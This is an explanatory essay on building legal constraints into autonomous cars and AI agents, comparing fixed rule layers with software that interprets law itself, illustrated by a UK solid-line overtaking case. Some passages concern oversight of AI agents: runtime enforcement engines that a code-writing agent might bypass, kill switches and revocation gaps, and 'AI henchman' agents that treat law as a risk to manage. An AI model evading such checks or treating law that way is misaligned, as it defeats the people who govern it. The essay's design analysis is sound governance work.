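# Legal rules in autonomous software: a fixed rule layer or reasoning by the software itself

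## The two designs and the distinction between them

Autonomous software chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, cyber defence programs, which detect and block attacks on computer networks, and AI agents, which are language models (systems trained to read and produce text) with access to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The law limits what such software may do, and its makers have to ensure that it stays within those limits while it runs. They can write the limits down beforehand in a form that a computer can check, or they can leave the software to interpret the law as cases arise. The choice determines who decides what the law means in a particular case, and when.

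### Why no operator applies the law

Software that runs without an operator can still be under human control. Tim McFarland, who studies the law of military technology, argues in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021) that autonomy is a form of control that people apply in advance instead of in real time. His simplest example is a firewall, a device at the edge of a network that lets each piece of traffic through or blocks it according to programmed requirements. He says the same holds for software that adjusts its own rules as it runs, because its developers chose how it adjusts them. His argument is easier to accept for a firewall than for a trained model. McFarland grants that an operator may not know the precise rules adaptive software is following at a given moment, and an operator would very much want to know any rules that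 set legal limits.

Makers leave the operator out for practical reasons. McFarland notes that software in cyber operations may have to respond within milliseconds. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, makes the same case for network defence, where a few seconds can separate an effective response from devastating damage. Sometimes the software cannot contact a human. The developers of Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled centrifuges at the Natanz nuclear facility in Iran, expected it to run where it could not reach the internet, so they put all of its logic into the code. For a driverless taxi, operating without a driver is the purpose of the product.

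The law has long relied on people to interpret its rules as they act. Hollis (2017), writing about the laws of war, points out that humans assess whether conduct is lawful. A human driver who meets an odd case on the road interprets the rule on the spot, mostly without noticing. Without a driver, either a developer must interpret the rule in advance or the software must interpret it while running.

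Moving law into software must preserve the legal constraint, which is a legal prohibition, duty or condition that limits what the software may do. Not every legal provision is a constraint. Legalese's *Constitutive vs Regulative Rules*, a guide for people who write legal provisions as code, offers a rule of thumb, which is to ask whether someone can breach the provision over time. For example, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of the official guide for road users in Britain, contains a duty to use headlights at night, which a driver can breach, and a definition of night (from half an hour after sunset to half an hour before sunrise), which nobody can breach. Software still needs the definition to perform the duty.

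*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article on AI agents, observes that the law, strictly speaking, commands human beings, and proposes that it also place duties on the agents themselves. Unless a legislature adopts that proposal, a person or company is responsible for keeping software within its constraints.

Some constraints are also harder for a machine to follow than others. In *LAWS and the Law*, a paper on autonomous weapons, Schieman (2022) names three difficulties: rules are of many kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and whoever follows them has to reason across all of them at once. Traffic law has the same features on a small scale. A speed limit is a number, but driving without due care and attention is not defined by one, and a police officer's signal can require a driver to do what a road marking would otherwise forbid.

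### A van on a solid line

One traffic case shows most of the problem. A driverless car in Britain comes up behind a delivery van stopped at the kerb to unload. Double white lines divide the road, and the line nearer the car is solid. The lane is too narrow for the car to squeeze past, so it can either wait or cross the line into the oncoming lane.

Rule 129 of the Highway Code governs the case. Drivers "MUST NOT cross or straddle" the solid line unless it is safe and they need to enter adjoining premises or a side road. The relevant exception lets a driver go over the line to pass a "stationary" vehicle, but only if that is "necessary" and the road is "clear". The same exception covers overtaking a pedal cycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less.

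A speed of zero is not enough to decide whether the van is "stationary", because a van at the back of a traffic queue also has a speed of zero, and so does one whose driver is about to pull away. Rule 129 does not specify how much empty road the car needs for the road to be "clear", or whether a cyclist on the far side counts. "Necessary" is the hardest of the three. The car could always wait, so whether it needs to pass depends on how long a wait a driver has to put up with, and the rule gives no figure. Lawyers say such words have open texture, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how they apply to new cases.

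The Code is a summary. The binding text is paragraph 9 of Part 7 of Schedule 9 to *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016*. It allows the driver to cross if it is "safe" and "necessary" to do so, and does not use the word "clear". It also lists more permitted purposes, including avoiding an accident, circumstances outside the driver's control, and complying with the direction of a uniformed constable. A developer who encoded rule 129 word for word would produce a car that would not cross the line to avoid a collision, although the law permits it.

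Waiting could also be unlawful, because the same paragraph of the Regulations forbids vehicles to stop along such a marking, subject to exceptions. The van is covered by one, which allows a vehicle to stop for as long as is necessary to load or unload goods if it cannot do the job without stopping there. The car behind it would need another, and the nearest is for a vehicle whose controller "is prevented from proceeding by circumstances outside the person's control". This wording assumes that a person is in control, and it leaves room for argument about whether a car is prevented from proceeding if it could lawfully have gone round. A designer who treats waiting as always lawful has therefore adopted one interpretation of the exception.

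### Static and dynamic encoding

Static encoding means fixing the meaning of a legal constraint before use, in a form that changes only when people revise it. For the van, developers and lawyers would replace the words of the rule with tests. They might decide that "stationary" means no movement for ten seconds, that "clear" means no detected road user in the opposite lane over the length of the manoeuvre plus a margin, and that "necessary" means that the remaining gap is narrower than the car and the van has not moved for half a minute. (These figures are invented.) Every car in the fleet then applies those tests. If a court later reads "necessary" more strictly, the cars keep applying the old test until somebody changes it.

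In dynamic encoding, the software works out what the law requires in each case while it runs. The car would hold the text of the rule, perhaps with the Regulations and some court decisions, and apply it to a description of the scene. It could take into account things that no one listed beforehand, such as a van driver who has just climbed back into the cab. Nobody at the manufacturer would have decided what "necessary" means in that situation. In McFarland's terms, people still exercise control in advance, but they do so by fixing a procedure for finding the answer rather than the answer itself.

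Which approach looks workable depends a good deal on how much the makers can foresee. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* distinguishes two cases within cyber operations. In an offensive operation, the planners generally know the expected effects beforehand, so they can design the software for lawful use. An automatic "hack-back", which answers an attack by causing effects in another state, is less straightforward because the software itself would have to make complex legal and factual assessments.

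Another argument for dynamic encoding concerns scale. Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, imagine a manufacturer with customers in France, Australia and the United States. It could hardcode each country's legal logic into the cars it ships there, but they think this would take a tremendous amount of work and scale poorly. They would prefer cars that arrive ready to learn and apply local law. The argument has some force, though less for cars than for other software. A carmaker sells into a limited number of legal systems and can prepare for each, whereas an AI agent that handles contracts or personal data may encounter a new country's law in the middle of a task.

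Their own method also shows that static and dynamic encodings must be distinguished carefully. It combines language models with legal decision paths, which are chains of questions drawn from a statute, and with Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities. They apply it to a section of the California Vehicle Code so that a car can decide whether to start or stop its engine. The car calculates with an explicit structure, which looks static, but the definition depends on who revises that structure. The encoding is static if engineers must approve each new version, even one drafted by a language model, and dynamic if the car builds a new version for itself when it crosses a border.

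### Where the rule is held and when someone interprets it

Discussions of the two designs usually confuse two questions. The first is whether the system holds the rule outside the planner (the part that plans actions) or inside it. The second is about time, and the terms "static" and "dynamic" apply only to this question. Each question has two answers, so there are four combinations.

| | Interpretation before use | Interpretation during use |
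|---|---|---|
| **Rule outside the planner** | A fixed rule layer | A separate model that judges legality |
| **Rule inside the planner** | A rule trained or programmed into the planner | A planner that reads the law |

A rule layer is a component, separate from the planner, that holds the encoded constraints and checks proposed actions against them. In the van case, the planner proposes to cross the line and the layer runs its tests for "stationary", "clear" and "necessary". It does this at an enforcement point, where every action must pass and the system can allow, change or block it. The planner itself does not need to contain any legal rules. A firewall works in the same way, but checks packets of data instead of manoeuvres.

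A second model could replace the tests at the same enforcement point. It would receive the proposed manoeuvre, a description of the scene and the text of rule 129, and return a judgement on whether crossing would be lawful. The check would still be outside the planner, but the second model would interpret the rule while the vehicle is driving.

Developers can also build the rule into the planner itself, without stating it separately. They might attach a heavy penalty to crossing a solid line, so that the planner crosses only when every alternative scores worse, or they might train it on recordings of drivers who kept to the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys methods of bringing legal requirements into the modules that an automated car uses to perceive its surroundings, predict what others will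 do and plan its path. It identifies significant challenges in combining reliable perception with legal compliance and the need to justify decisions. This difficulty arises in all four combinations, because even a perfect encoding of "stationary" will not help if the car's sensors report a slowly rolling van as stopped.

Last, the planner may read the law itself. *Law-Following AI* proposes agents that would find the laws that apply, reason about them, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Obedience to law would be one of their "basic drives". The proposal would let such an agent sometimes take an action that it judges may be illegal. A fixed layer has this discretion only if its designers write it in.

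People who argue about static versus dynamic encoding usually have in mind the fixed rule layer and the planner that reads the law. *Law-Following AI* contrasts its own proposal with hard-coding a small, fixed set of formal rules before deployment, which specifies when the law is interpreted but not whether the rules are applied inside or outside the planner. The two designs differ in both respects, so comparing only them leaves unclear which difference produces an advantage. If a fixed layer yields good records, the reason may be that it is outside the planner, and a separate model at the same enforcement point could then log every proposal too. If it responds quickly, the reason is more likely that someone interpreted the law months earlier, and a rule programmed into the planner would have the same advantage.

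### How the question arose

For a long time only the fixed rule layer was practical. In the 1980s researchers wrote statutes, including the British Nationality Act, as logic programs. The legal expert systems that came out of this work gave answers to a person, who then decided what to do. Driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons removed that person from the decision. Constant and colleagues cite 2017 work by Prakken on embedding traffic rules in self-driving cars, which discussed the difficulty logic-based systems have with open-textured concepts such as reasonableness. They also cite later work by Zurek and colleagues on building humanitarian law into weapons. According to *Law-Following AI*, much of the legal scholarship of this period took hard-coding for granted because its writers assumed that computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. Language models undermined that assumption.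 By 2025 the leading ones could reason about statutes "with some reliability", in the article's words, and search for current legislation and case law, and their developers were already instructing them to obey the law.

### Four claims about the two designs

Four claims recur in comparisons of the fixed rule layer with software that interprets the law itself:

1. The fixed layer is easier to govern and audit.
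2. Reasoning software is faster.
3. Reasoning software is harder to verify.
4. Reasoning software is harder to deploy reliably.

Governing a system means being able to inspect and change the rules by which it acts. Auditing it means examining records after an action to establish what the system did, under which rule and on what facts. A manufacturer might be able to govern its cars but not audit them, for instance if they carry a readable test for "clear" but keep no record of what the sensors reported when the cars crossed the line.

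"Faster" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the software takes less time over a single decision, or that a manufacturer can start selling in a new country sooner, which is the meaning that concerns Constant and colleagues. Margulies compares the speed of software with that of a human operator. This comparison cannot favour either design, because neither uses a human operator.

Verification means showing before use, by proof or by testing, that the software meets a stated requirement. For the van, engineers would first have to state the requirement, and they can hardly test "cross only when necessary" until somebody has said what would count as a wrong answer. Reliable deployment is broader, because the software must keep meeting the requirement across a whole fleet, on roads the testers never saw, and after each change to the model or the law.

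## Writing legal rules as code in a separate layer

To build a fixed rule layer, developers have to turn legal text into conditions that a computer can evaluate and use the results to control what the software does. This takes eight steps. Developers select the provisions that apply, settle what they mean, write them in a formal language, link each term to the software's data, place the check where it can block an action, decide what the software does when an action is blocked, record the result of the check, and revise the rules when the law changes.

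### Selecting the provisions and settling their meaning

The road marking determines which rule applies. If the nearer of the two white lines is broken, rule 128 of the Highway Code, set out in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, lets a driver cross to overtake if it is safe and the manoeuvre ends before a solid line begins. If the nearer line is solid, paragraph 9 of *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, in the Traffic Signs Regulations, applies. Developers need the whole paragraph, including the ban on stopping and all eight purposes that can justify crossing.

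Which traffic laws apply also depends on where the car is. The US Federal Highway Administration designed a proof of concept that connects a database of traffic laws to a standard automated driving platform. The car can download the database before a trip or query it by radio when it enters a new area. The planning and control modules receive the laws as input, so the design helps the car select the applicable laws but does not separately check that it follows them.

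The next step is to replace the words of the provision with tests, such as the invented ones for the van. The Regulations require the crossing to be "safe" rather than the road to be "clear", so the test of an empty opposite lane now has to stand for "safe". A lawyer who reviews the tests can immediately see that the ten-second test for "stationary" is redundant, because any van that passes the half-minute test for "necessary" has already passed it.

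Other mismatches are harder to see. Westhofen and colleagues, engineers at the German Aerospace Center, formalised part of the German road traffic act and described the work in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022). The congruence problem, as they call it, is whether the legal interpretation of a rule and the system's interpretation have the same meaning. A lawyer and an engineer can both approve a specification containing the word "necessary" while one is thinking of the purpose of the journey and the other of the width of the gap. The problem matters in practice because, as they note, United Nations regulations require makers to demonstrate that an automated driving system complies with local traffic rules.

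### The solid line in defeasible deontic logic

Once the developers have settled the rule's meaning, they can write it in defeasible deontic logic, which suits a prohibition with exceptions. "Deontic" refers to duties and permissions, and a defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. Five atoms, which are statements that are either true or false, describe the scene.

- `solid`: the line nearer the car is solid
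- `cross`: the car crosses or straddles that line
- `stationary`: the vehicle ahead is stationary
- `safe`: crossing is safe
- `necessary`: the car needs to cross in order to pass that vehicle

The prohibition, the permission and the priority between them take one line each:

```
r1:   solid  ⇒  Forbidden(cross)
r2:   solid, stationary, safe, necessary  ⇒  Permitted(cross)
r2 > r1
```

The arrow means "normally leads to", and the commas mean "and". *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, so r1 and r2 contradict each other whenever both apply. The last line resolves the conflict in favour of r2. A reasoning program accepts a rule's conclusion if the facts meet all the rule's conditions and no rule of equal or greater strength supports the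 opposite.

In situation A, the van driver is carrying boxes into a shop. The van has not moved for forty seconds, the gap is too narrow, and the opposite lane is empty. Both rules apply, but r2 defeats r1, so the program concludes `Permitted(cross)`. Situation B is the same except that a motorcycle is approaching in the opposite lane. The fact `safe` is now missing, so only r1 applies and the program concludes `Forbidden(cross)`.

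The program treats a missing fact as false. If the sensors cannot determine whether the opposite lane is empty, the permission does not apply and the prohibition stands, which is the cautious result. But if snow covers the line and the car does not detect it, `solid` is missing, so r1 does not apply and the program does not prohibit crossing. Developers therefore have to check what happens when each atom is missing.

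Paragraph 9 has seven other permitted purposes, and each can become another rule with its own priority over r1. To cover avoiding an accident, for example, the developers would add an atom and a rule r3 without changing r1 or r2. The logic also has strict rules and defeaters. Strict rules allow no exceptions, so they suit definitions such as the Highway Code's definition of night. Defeaters block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one.

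Logicians have long disagreed about whether a norm can be true or false. A command such as "close the door" is neither, a difficulty they call Jørgensen's dilemma. Input/output logic avoids it by treating a norm as a pair, with conditions as the input and a duty or permission as the output. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) programmed a version of this logic and found that full precision requires complicated formulas. For example, the complete formula for a one-sentence rule that anyone who is blond or has no tie on should leave the room has eight variables, and Wiles concedes that "no lawyer will ever write it".

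He also asked GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to translate four English legal statements into his notation. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm, and two of those put a duty on the wrong people. Newer models may well make fewer such errors, but the test still shows that the fact that a program runs is no evidence of a faithful translation, whoever wrote it.

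### The same rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes what holds over time. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2022) reviews its use for automated vehicles, where researchers have written specifications ranging from collision avoidance to complex rules of the road. They use the specifications to verify a vehicle's behaviour, to monitor it and to generate behaviour that complies. The solid-line rule becomes a single condition:

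```
G ( (solid ∧ cross)  →  (stationary ∧ safe ∧ necessary) )
```

The letter G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow here means "if … then", without exceptions. The formula therefore requires that whenever the line is solid and the car is over it, the van is stationary and the crossing is both safe and necessary. A monitor repeatedly evaluates the part inside the brackets, and the car breaks the rule if that part is ever false. The table assumes that the car crosses in both situations.

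| Moment | What the car does | Situation A (lane empty) | Situation B (motorcycle approaching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits behind the van | Holds, because `cross` is false | Holds, because `cross` is false |
| 2 | Moves over the line | Holds, because all three conditions are true | Fails, because `safe` is false |
| 3 | Passes the van | Holds | Fails |
| 4 | Returns to its lane | Holds, because `cross` is false | Holds, because `cross` is false |

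Both encodings accept the crossing in situation A and reject it in situation B, but their results mean different things. The deontic program gives the legal status of an action the car has not yet taken. The temporal formula classifies a sequence of moments, and the sequence in situation B complies if the car waits. The rule layer can use the formula to check an action beforehand only by running it on the planner's forecast of the next few seconds, so errors in the forecast can make the check wrong.

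The formula has a further difficulty if the van pulls away while the car is alongside. `stationary` turns false with the car in the oncoming lane, and the monitor reports a breach that the car can no longer avoid. The developers could instead check the conditions only at the moment when the car starts to cross:

```
G ( (solid ∧ ¬cross ∧ X cross)  →  (stationary ∧ safe ∧ necessary) )
```

Here ¬ means "not" and X means "at the next moment". Under this version, the van's departure does not put the car in violation, but neither would a motorcycle that appears halfway through. The Regulations fit the continuous check better, since their exception covers straddling the line as well as driving across it. A separate exception for circumstances outside the driver's control might then cover the car stranded by the van's departure. The developers have to choose one of these readings, which determines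 whether the left-hand side of the coded rule contains `cross` or `¬cross ∧ X cross`.

Adding the other seven purposes also takes more care than in the deontic version, because the developers must rewrite the right-hand side of the one formula rather than add separate rules. But temporal logic handles duration well. Metric temporal logic, the variant used in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, attaches time limits to its operators, so the formula can include "has not moved for half a minute".

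### Grounding the terms: the Queensland encodings

Neither formula contains a measurement. Grounding links each term to the data the software uses to decide whether it is true. The most detailed published example is by Bhuiyan and colleagues, who translated the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, by hand. They first defined the atoms, using a fixed set of naming patterns because separate coders otherwise encode the same text very differently. They then marked the words that create duties, such as "must not", arranged each rule as an if-then statement, and wrote it in defeasible deontic logic.

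They also wrote one or more queries for every atom to a structured store of data about the car and the road. To decide whether a car could safely overtake, the program used methods from traffic research for calculating safe distances and safe lane changes. For a rule about vehicles making a U-turn "from the centre of the road", the program treated a vehicle as being at the centre if its lane number was less than the total number of lanes and at least the total divided by the lane number, rounded down.

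On a three-lane road, a vehicle in lane 2 passes, since 2 is at least 1 and less than 3. On a two-lane road, neither lane passes, because lane 1 fails the first condition and lane 2 fails the second. The test therefore never places a vehicle at the centre of a two-lane road, so any rule that depends on the atom never applies there. This error would remain even if the logic above the test were flawless.

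In one example, the automated car wants to overtake a long vehicle that is signalling a right turn and displaying a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign. The five rules that apply yield 38 atoms. The manoeuvre lasts 13.5 seconds, and the driving simulator reports the state of the scene every 0.05 seconds. At the moment the researchers examined, the facts included that the car could safely overtake but not that it had a clear view of approaching traffic. The reasoning program, Turnip, concluded that overtaking on the right was unlawful. When the researchers added the missing fact, Turnip concluded that overtaking was lawful.

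The researchers then compared the program's judgements with people's. They built forty overtaking manoeuvres from eight traffic scenarios. In each scenario, two manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal, and three were borderline, with values close to the program's thresholds. For example, if the program calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, 9 or 11 metres would be borderline and 1 or 20 metres would be clear. Thirty-two licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors, watched videos of the manoeuvres, and ten people judged each one. In clear cases, they agreed with the program 84% of the time on legality and 86% on the reason. In borderline cases, they agreed about 59% of the time on both.

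Bhuiyan and colleagues call the result promising. They had expected agreement near 50% in borderline cases, where people should be unsure, and close to 100% in clear ones. The more interesting result is that agreement in the clear cases fell short of this. They note that participants understood the rules differently, but say they have no information about why people chose as they did. A panel of drivers can show whether the thresholds match common opinion, but not whether a court would accept them. The whole test also took place in simulation, and the program did not run in real time.

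Developers can also check grounding against recorded traffic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) presents a method for turning German traffic law on dual carriageways into a formal language. The method's developers ran the encoded rules on a public dataset and found errors in their predicates, the definitions that connect legal terms to measurements. They also gained some insight into how far human drivers follow the rules.

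### From a verdict to an action

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a design that separates the rules from the car's decision-making, so that any autonomous vehicle can obtain the rules that apply in its situation. This separation makes the rules reusable, but the planner can still act against the advice. To enforce the rules, a rule layer has to sit between the planner and the controls and approve each manoeuvre before any steering command for it reaches the wheels.

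The developers must then decide what happens after the layer blocks an action. If it blocks an email, the software can usually leave the email unsent, but a moving car still has to do something. If the layer blocks the crossing in situation B, the car will stop behind the van, where stopping may be unlawful. The layer therefore has to check the fallback too. If it rejected both, the car would have no lawful option left, so the developers need to encode the exception for vehicles that circumstances prevent from proceeding, or rank the remaining options in advance.

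For each decision, the layer should record the proposed action, the facts and sensor readings behind them, the rules that applied, the rule that prevailed and the version of the rules in force. In situation B, the entry would show that r1 applied and that r2's `safe` condition failed because of a motorcycle at a stated distance. An investigator could then tell whether an error came from a rule or a sensor reading.

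The version of a rule matters because the law changes. The Highway Code's *Updates* page lists a change on 17 September 2023 to the national speed limit for built-up areas in Wales, which had been 30 mph. It also lists clarifications on 10 April 2025 to the parking rules for Scotland only. Even a changed number therefore has to be stored with the place where it applies and the date it takes effect. The official online text of Schedule 9 to *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* includes changes in force by 6 March 2026 and carries a warning that others may follow. Developers have to watch for such changes and should keep the old rules, because an investigator will need the version that applied on the day of an accident.

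### The British Nationality Act and the ethical governor

Early encodings covered only some of these steps. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot and colleagues (1986) wrote a large part of the 1981 Act in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Under one rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, a parent was a British citizen or was settled in the country. To answer a question about someone's citizenship, the program worked backwards from the conclusion to the facts it needed and prompted the user for them.

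The user therefore did the grounding. When the Act used an expression such as "good character", the program could prompt the user to say whether the person had one and accept the reply. Exceptions were harder for the researchers to handle. The Act treats a newborn infant found abandoned in the country as meeting the conditions for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown", so a program may have to withdraw its conclusion when new facts arrive. Defeasible logic handles such reasoning directly. The program needed no enforcement point because it gave an answer to a person and took no action itself.

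In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, centred his design for armed robots on an "ethical governor" that enforces the rules. He named it after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The ethical governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. Some of its constraints are prohibitions from the laws of war, and others are obligations from the mission's orders. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires the attack, so it holds fire by default. If an attack passes this test, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and property and looks for a weapon and firing position that keep that harm within limits.

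Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it in simulation. In one scenario, which they modelled on a real event in Afghanistan, an armed drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withholds fire because of the location. The scenario shows that the governor can stop a proposed attack. But the simulation supplied the facts that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery, so it did not test how the robot would identify them, which would be the hardest part on a real battlefield.

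### Judging an action by the steps before it

A driving manoeuvre is often lawful or unlawful on the facts of a few seconds. With AI agents, the breach may lie in a sequence of actions, each of them harmless. An agent that writes a sales report may read customer records, and it may send email, but sending the report to an outsider after reading the records could disclose personal data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose "policies on paths" for such cases. A path is the sequence of steps that the agent has taken so far. Each policy is a function:

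```
π(A, P, s*, Σ)  =  a number from 0 to 1
```

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path so far, and s* is the agent's proposed next step. Σ (sigma) is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have seen confidential data. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision.

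Their policy against leaking data shows how the function works. Every data source has a sensitivity level, and the policy engine tracks the highest level among the data the agent has accessed. If the proposed step sends something outside the organisation, the score is that level divided by the highest possible level. Otherwise the score is zero. Suppose the scale runs to 10. If the agent has read customer records with level 8, an email to an outsider scores 0.8. If it had read only public price lists with level 1, the same email would score 0.1.

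The engine combines the scores of all the policies into one:

```
v  =  1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)
```

If one policy is at 0.8 and another at 0.1, v is 1 − (0.2 × 0.9), or 0.82. The organisation sets thresholds that determine whether the engine lets the step pass, steers the agent (for instance, by adding a hint or asking a person for approval), or blocks the step and ends the task. Where regulation requires the organisation to guarantee control, Kaptein and colleagues want the engine to fail closed, meaning that if it fails, agents stop until it recovers.

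The framework shows why two common safeguards are insufficient. Ordinary access control checks only the agent and the type of action, so it cannot distinguish a harmless email from one that follows a confidential search. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a bad step less likely but cannot block it. The framework's combined score is harder to justify, because multiplying the terms gives a true probability only if violations of the different policies are independent. If two policies cover the same danger, it is counted twice, and ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a score of 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores together can block an action that no single policy would block, and they recommend running new policies first in a log-only mode.

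Individual policies can also have gaps. One proposed policy for high-risk agents blocks external actions unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. As written, the policy would let approval of one email also clear a different email later in the same task. To prevent this, a developer would have to tie each approval to a particular action.

The work is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kyvvu, the company all three work for, has a partial implementation, but its scores indicate how serious a concern is and have not been calibrated against actual violations. Agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step. Under Kaptein and colleagues' own distinction, this is enforcement only if the agent cannot skip the call, and they accept that an agent able to write and run code might find a way around it.

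### The legal interlock

An organisation can control its agents by writing its own policies, but an outsider who deals with one of those agents may not know who is responsible for it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that such policies can specify which resources an agent may access but do not settle the authority under which it acts. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture starts with a registry, where each AI system or data set has an entry linking it to at least one legal person, which may be a human or a company. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate, is cryptographically bound to the entry and governs what the agent may do. If a company's purchasing agent placed an order, the seller could in principle find out which company was responsible and whether the agent had authority to buy.

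The "legal interlock" is the part of the architecture that handles verdicts on an agent's acts and the records of them. It can work with clauses internal to one organisation or shared by several. The instrument may also contain a legal context clause, which brings in the legislation, regulation and court decisions that apply to an act at the time the agent performs it. In the van example, such a clause would replace the developers' periodic revision of the rules with a reference to current law.

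Whether this is static encoding depends on how the system evaluates the clauses. Blycha and colleagues provide for both deterministic clauses and what they call semantic evaluation. A deterministic clause works like r1 and r2. If the system instead works out the meaning of a legal text when the agent acts, the encoding is dynamic, even though the check is still outside the planner.

A check that relies on a central registry also needs a rule for an agent that loses its connection. The simplest rule is to fail closed, which blocks any action the agent cannot check. This works for an agent that sends emails or places orders, but much less well for a vehicle in traffic, which needs authority for whatever it does next, including pulling over. The agent could carry a signed copy of its instrument that stays valid for a limited time and covers only a few actions, such as completing a manoeuvre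 or returning to base. A longer validity period would cover longer outages, but it could also delay the effect of a revocation. Blycha and colleagues want the responsible person to be able to revoke an agent's authority, which they call a legal kill switch, but an agent that is out of contact cannot receive the revocation. If its copy lasts an hour, it may keep acting for up to an hour after its authority has been revoked.

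Blycha and colleagues have published two open protocols, LARC and AURA, for the legal interlock architecture. They say its formal specification, threat model and empirical validation are still open questions, so for now the architecture is a proposal.

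## Software that interprets the law itself

A language model can take over much of the interpreting that developers do for a fixed rule layer, because it can apply a provision that nobody has translated into conditions. Its makers can supply the law by training the model on it, writing the legal text into the model's instructions, or letting the model search for statutes and cases when a question arises.

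### Training, instructions and retrieval

A model learns a good deal of law from its training text, which includes statutes, judgments and commentary. Developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a method called Constitutional AI. A model judges possible answers against a written list of principles, and the developers use those judgements to train it towards the answers that fit better. According to *Law-Following AI*, the 2023 list included a principle to choose the response least associated with illegal, fraudulent or manipulative activity. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, required them to comply with applicable laws.

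Neither document explains what any particular law requires. The developers train the model to generally prefer the lawful answer, and the model works out in use which laws apply and what they mean. Training can also fix an interpretation. If developers reward a driving model for crossing a solid line only after the van ahead has stood still for half a minute, they have decided in advance when crossing is "necessary". That encoding is static, even though nobody can read the rule in the finished model. In both cases, the developers must retrain the model to change what it learned.

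Language models are also unreliable at recalling law. On LegalBench, a set of tests of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. In 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 sanction over a brief that cited nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT. Newer models do better, but their training data cannot include statutes passed after training ended.

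Developers can put the legal text in the model's instructions so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. For the van, they would include paragraph 9 of Part 7 of Schedule 9 to the Traffic Signs Regulations, perhaps with their lawyers' guidance on the word "necessary". They set the text and guidance in advance, can replace either without retraining the model, and can record which version it had. During use, the model decides how the words apply to the van. More precise guidance leaves the model less to decide. If the guidance defines "necessary" as a wait of half a minute, the encoding of that word becomes static.

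This works for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that handles contracts one day and personal data the next needs retrieval, in which the model searches a collection of legal sources and reads the results. The developers choose the collection and the search tool, but the model decides what to search for, which results matter and what they mean, so it selects the applicable law as well as interpreting it. A new statute is available as soon as someone adds it to the collection. But a poor query can return a prohibition without its exception, and the model may then misapply the law even if it reasons carefully.

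Developers can combine all three by training the model to be inclined to obey the law, putting the laws that always apply to its work in its instructions, and having it retrieve the rest.

### A model at the solid line

Suppose the driverless car behind the van uses a language model with a search tool instead of the fixed tests. The van has not moved for forty seconds, the gap is too narrow, and the opposite lane is empty. The van driver has just shut the rear doors and is climbing back into the cab.

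1. **Describing the scene.** The model receives camera images or a written description from the car's perception software. If the description leaves out the driver, no later step can put her back.
2. **Finding the rule.** A search for overtaking across a solid line returns rule 129 of the Highway Code. The model should go on to paragraph 9 of the Regulations, which is the binding text and also restricts stopping.
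3. **Reading the exception.** Of the eight purposes that can justify crossing, only passing a stationary vehicle fits the scene. The crossing must also be safe and necessary.
4. **Judging the facts.** The van is stationary and the lane is empty. Since the van will probably leave within seconds, the model concludes that crossing is not necessary yet.
5. **Acting.** The car needs a manoeuvre rather than a legal opinion, so the model has to turn its conclusion into an instruction to wait and look again shortly. It also has to find a lawful basis for waiting.

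The invented fixed tests would have let the car cross, because the van had been standing still for more than half a minute. The model's answer looks like the better reading of "necessary". But because the model is free to interpret the word, it could also classify a crossing as necessary when a passenger is late for a train. The fixed tests rule out that mistake because they contain nothing about passengers. Engineers would also need to test repeatedly whether the model gives the same answer when the scene description changes slightly.

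### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that agents able to do whatever a human expert can do at a computer should be designed to follow the law. The proposal does not cover cars, although much of its reasoning applies to them.

The proposal starts from the relationship between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. A loyal agent could still treat the law as merely a risk to manage. O'Keefe and colleagues call this an "AI henchman" and compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police have no reason to stop him. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The law of agency already gives human agents no duty to obey an unlawful instruction.

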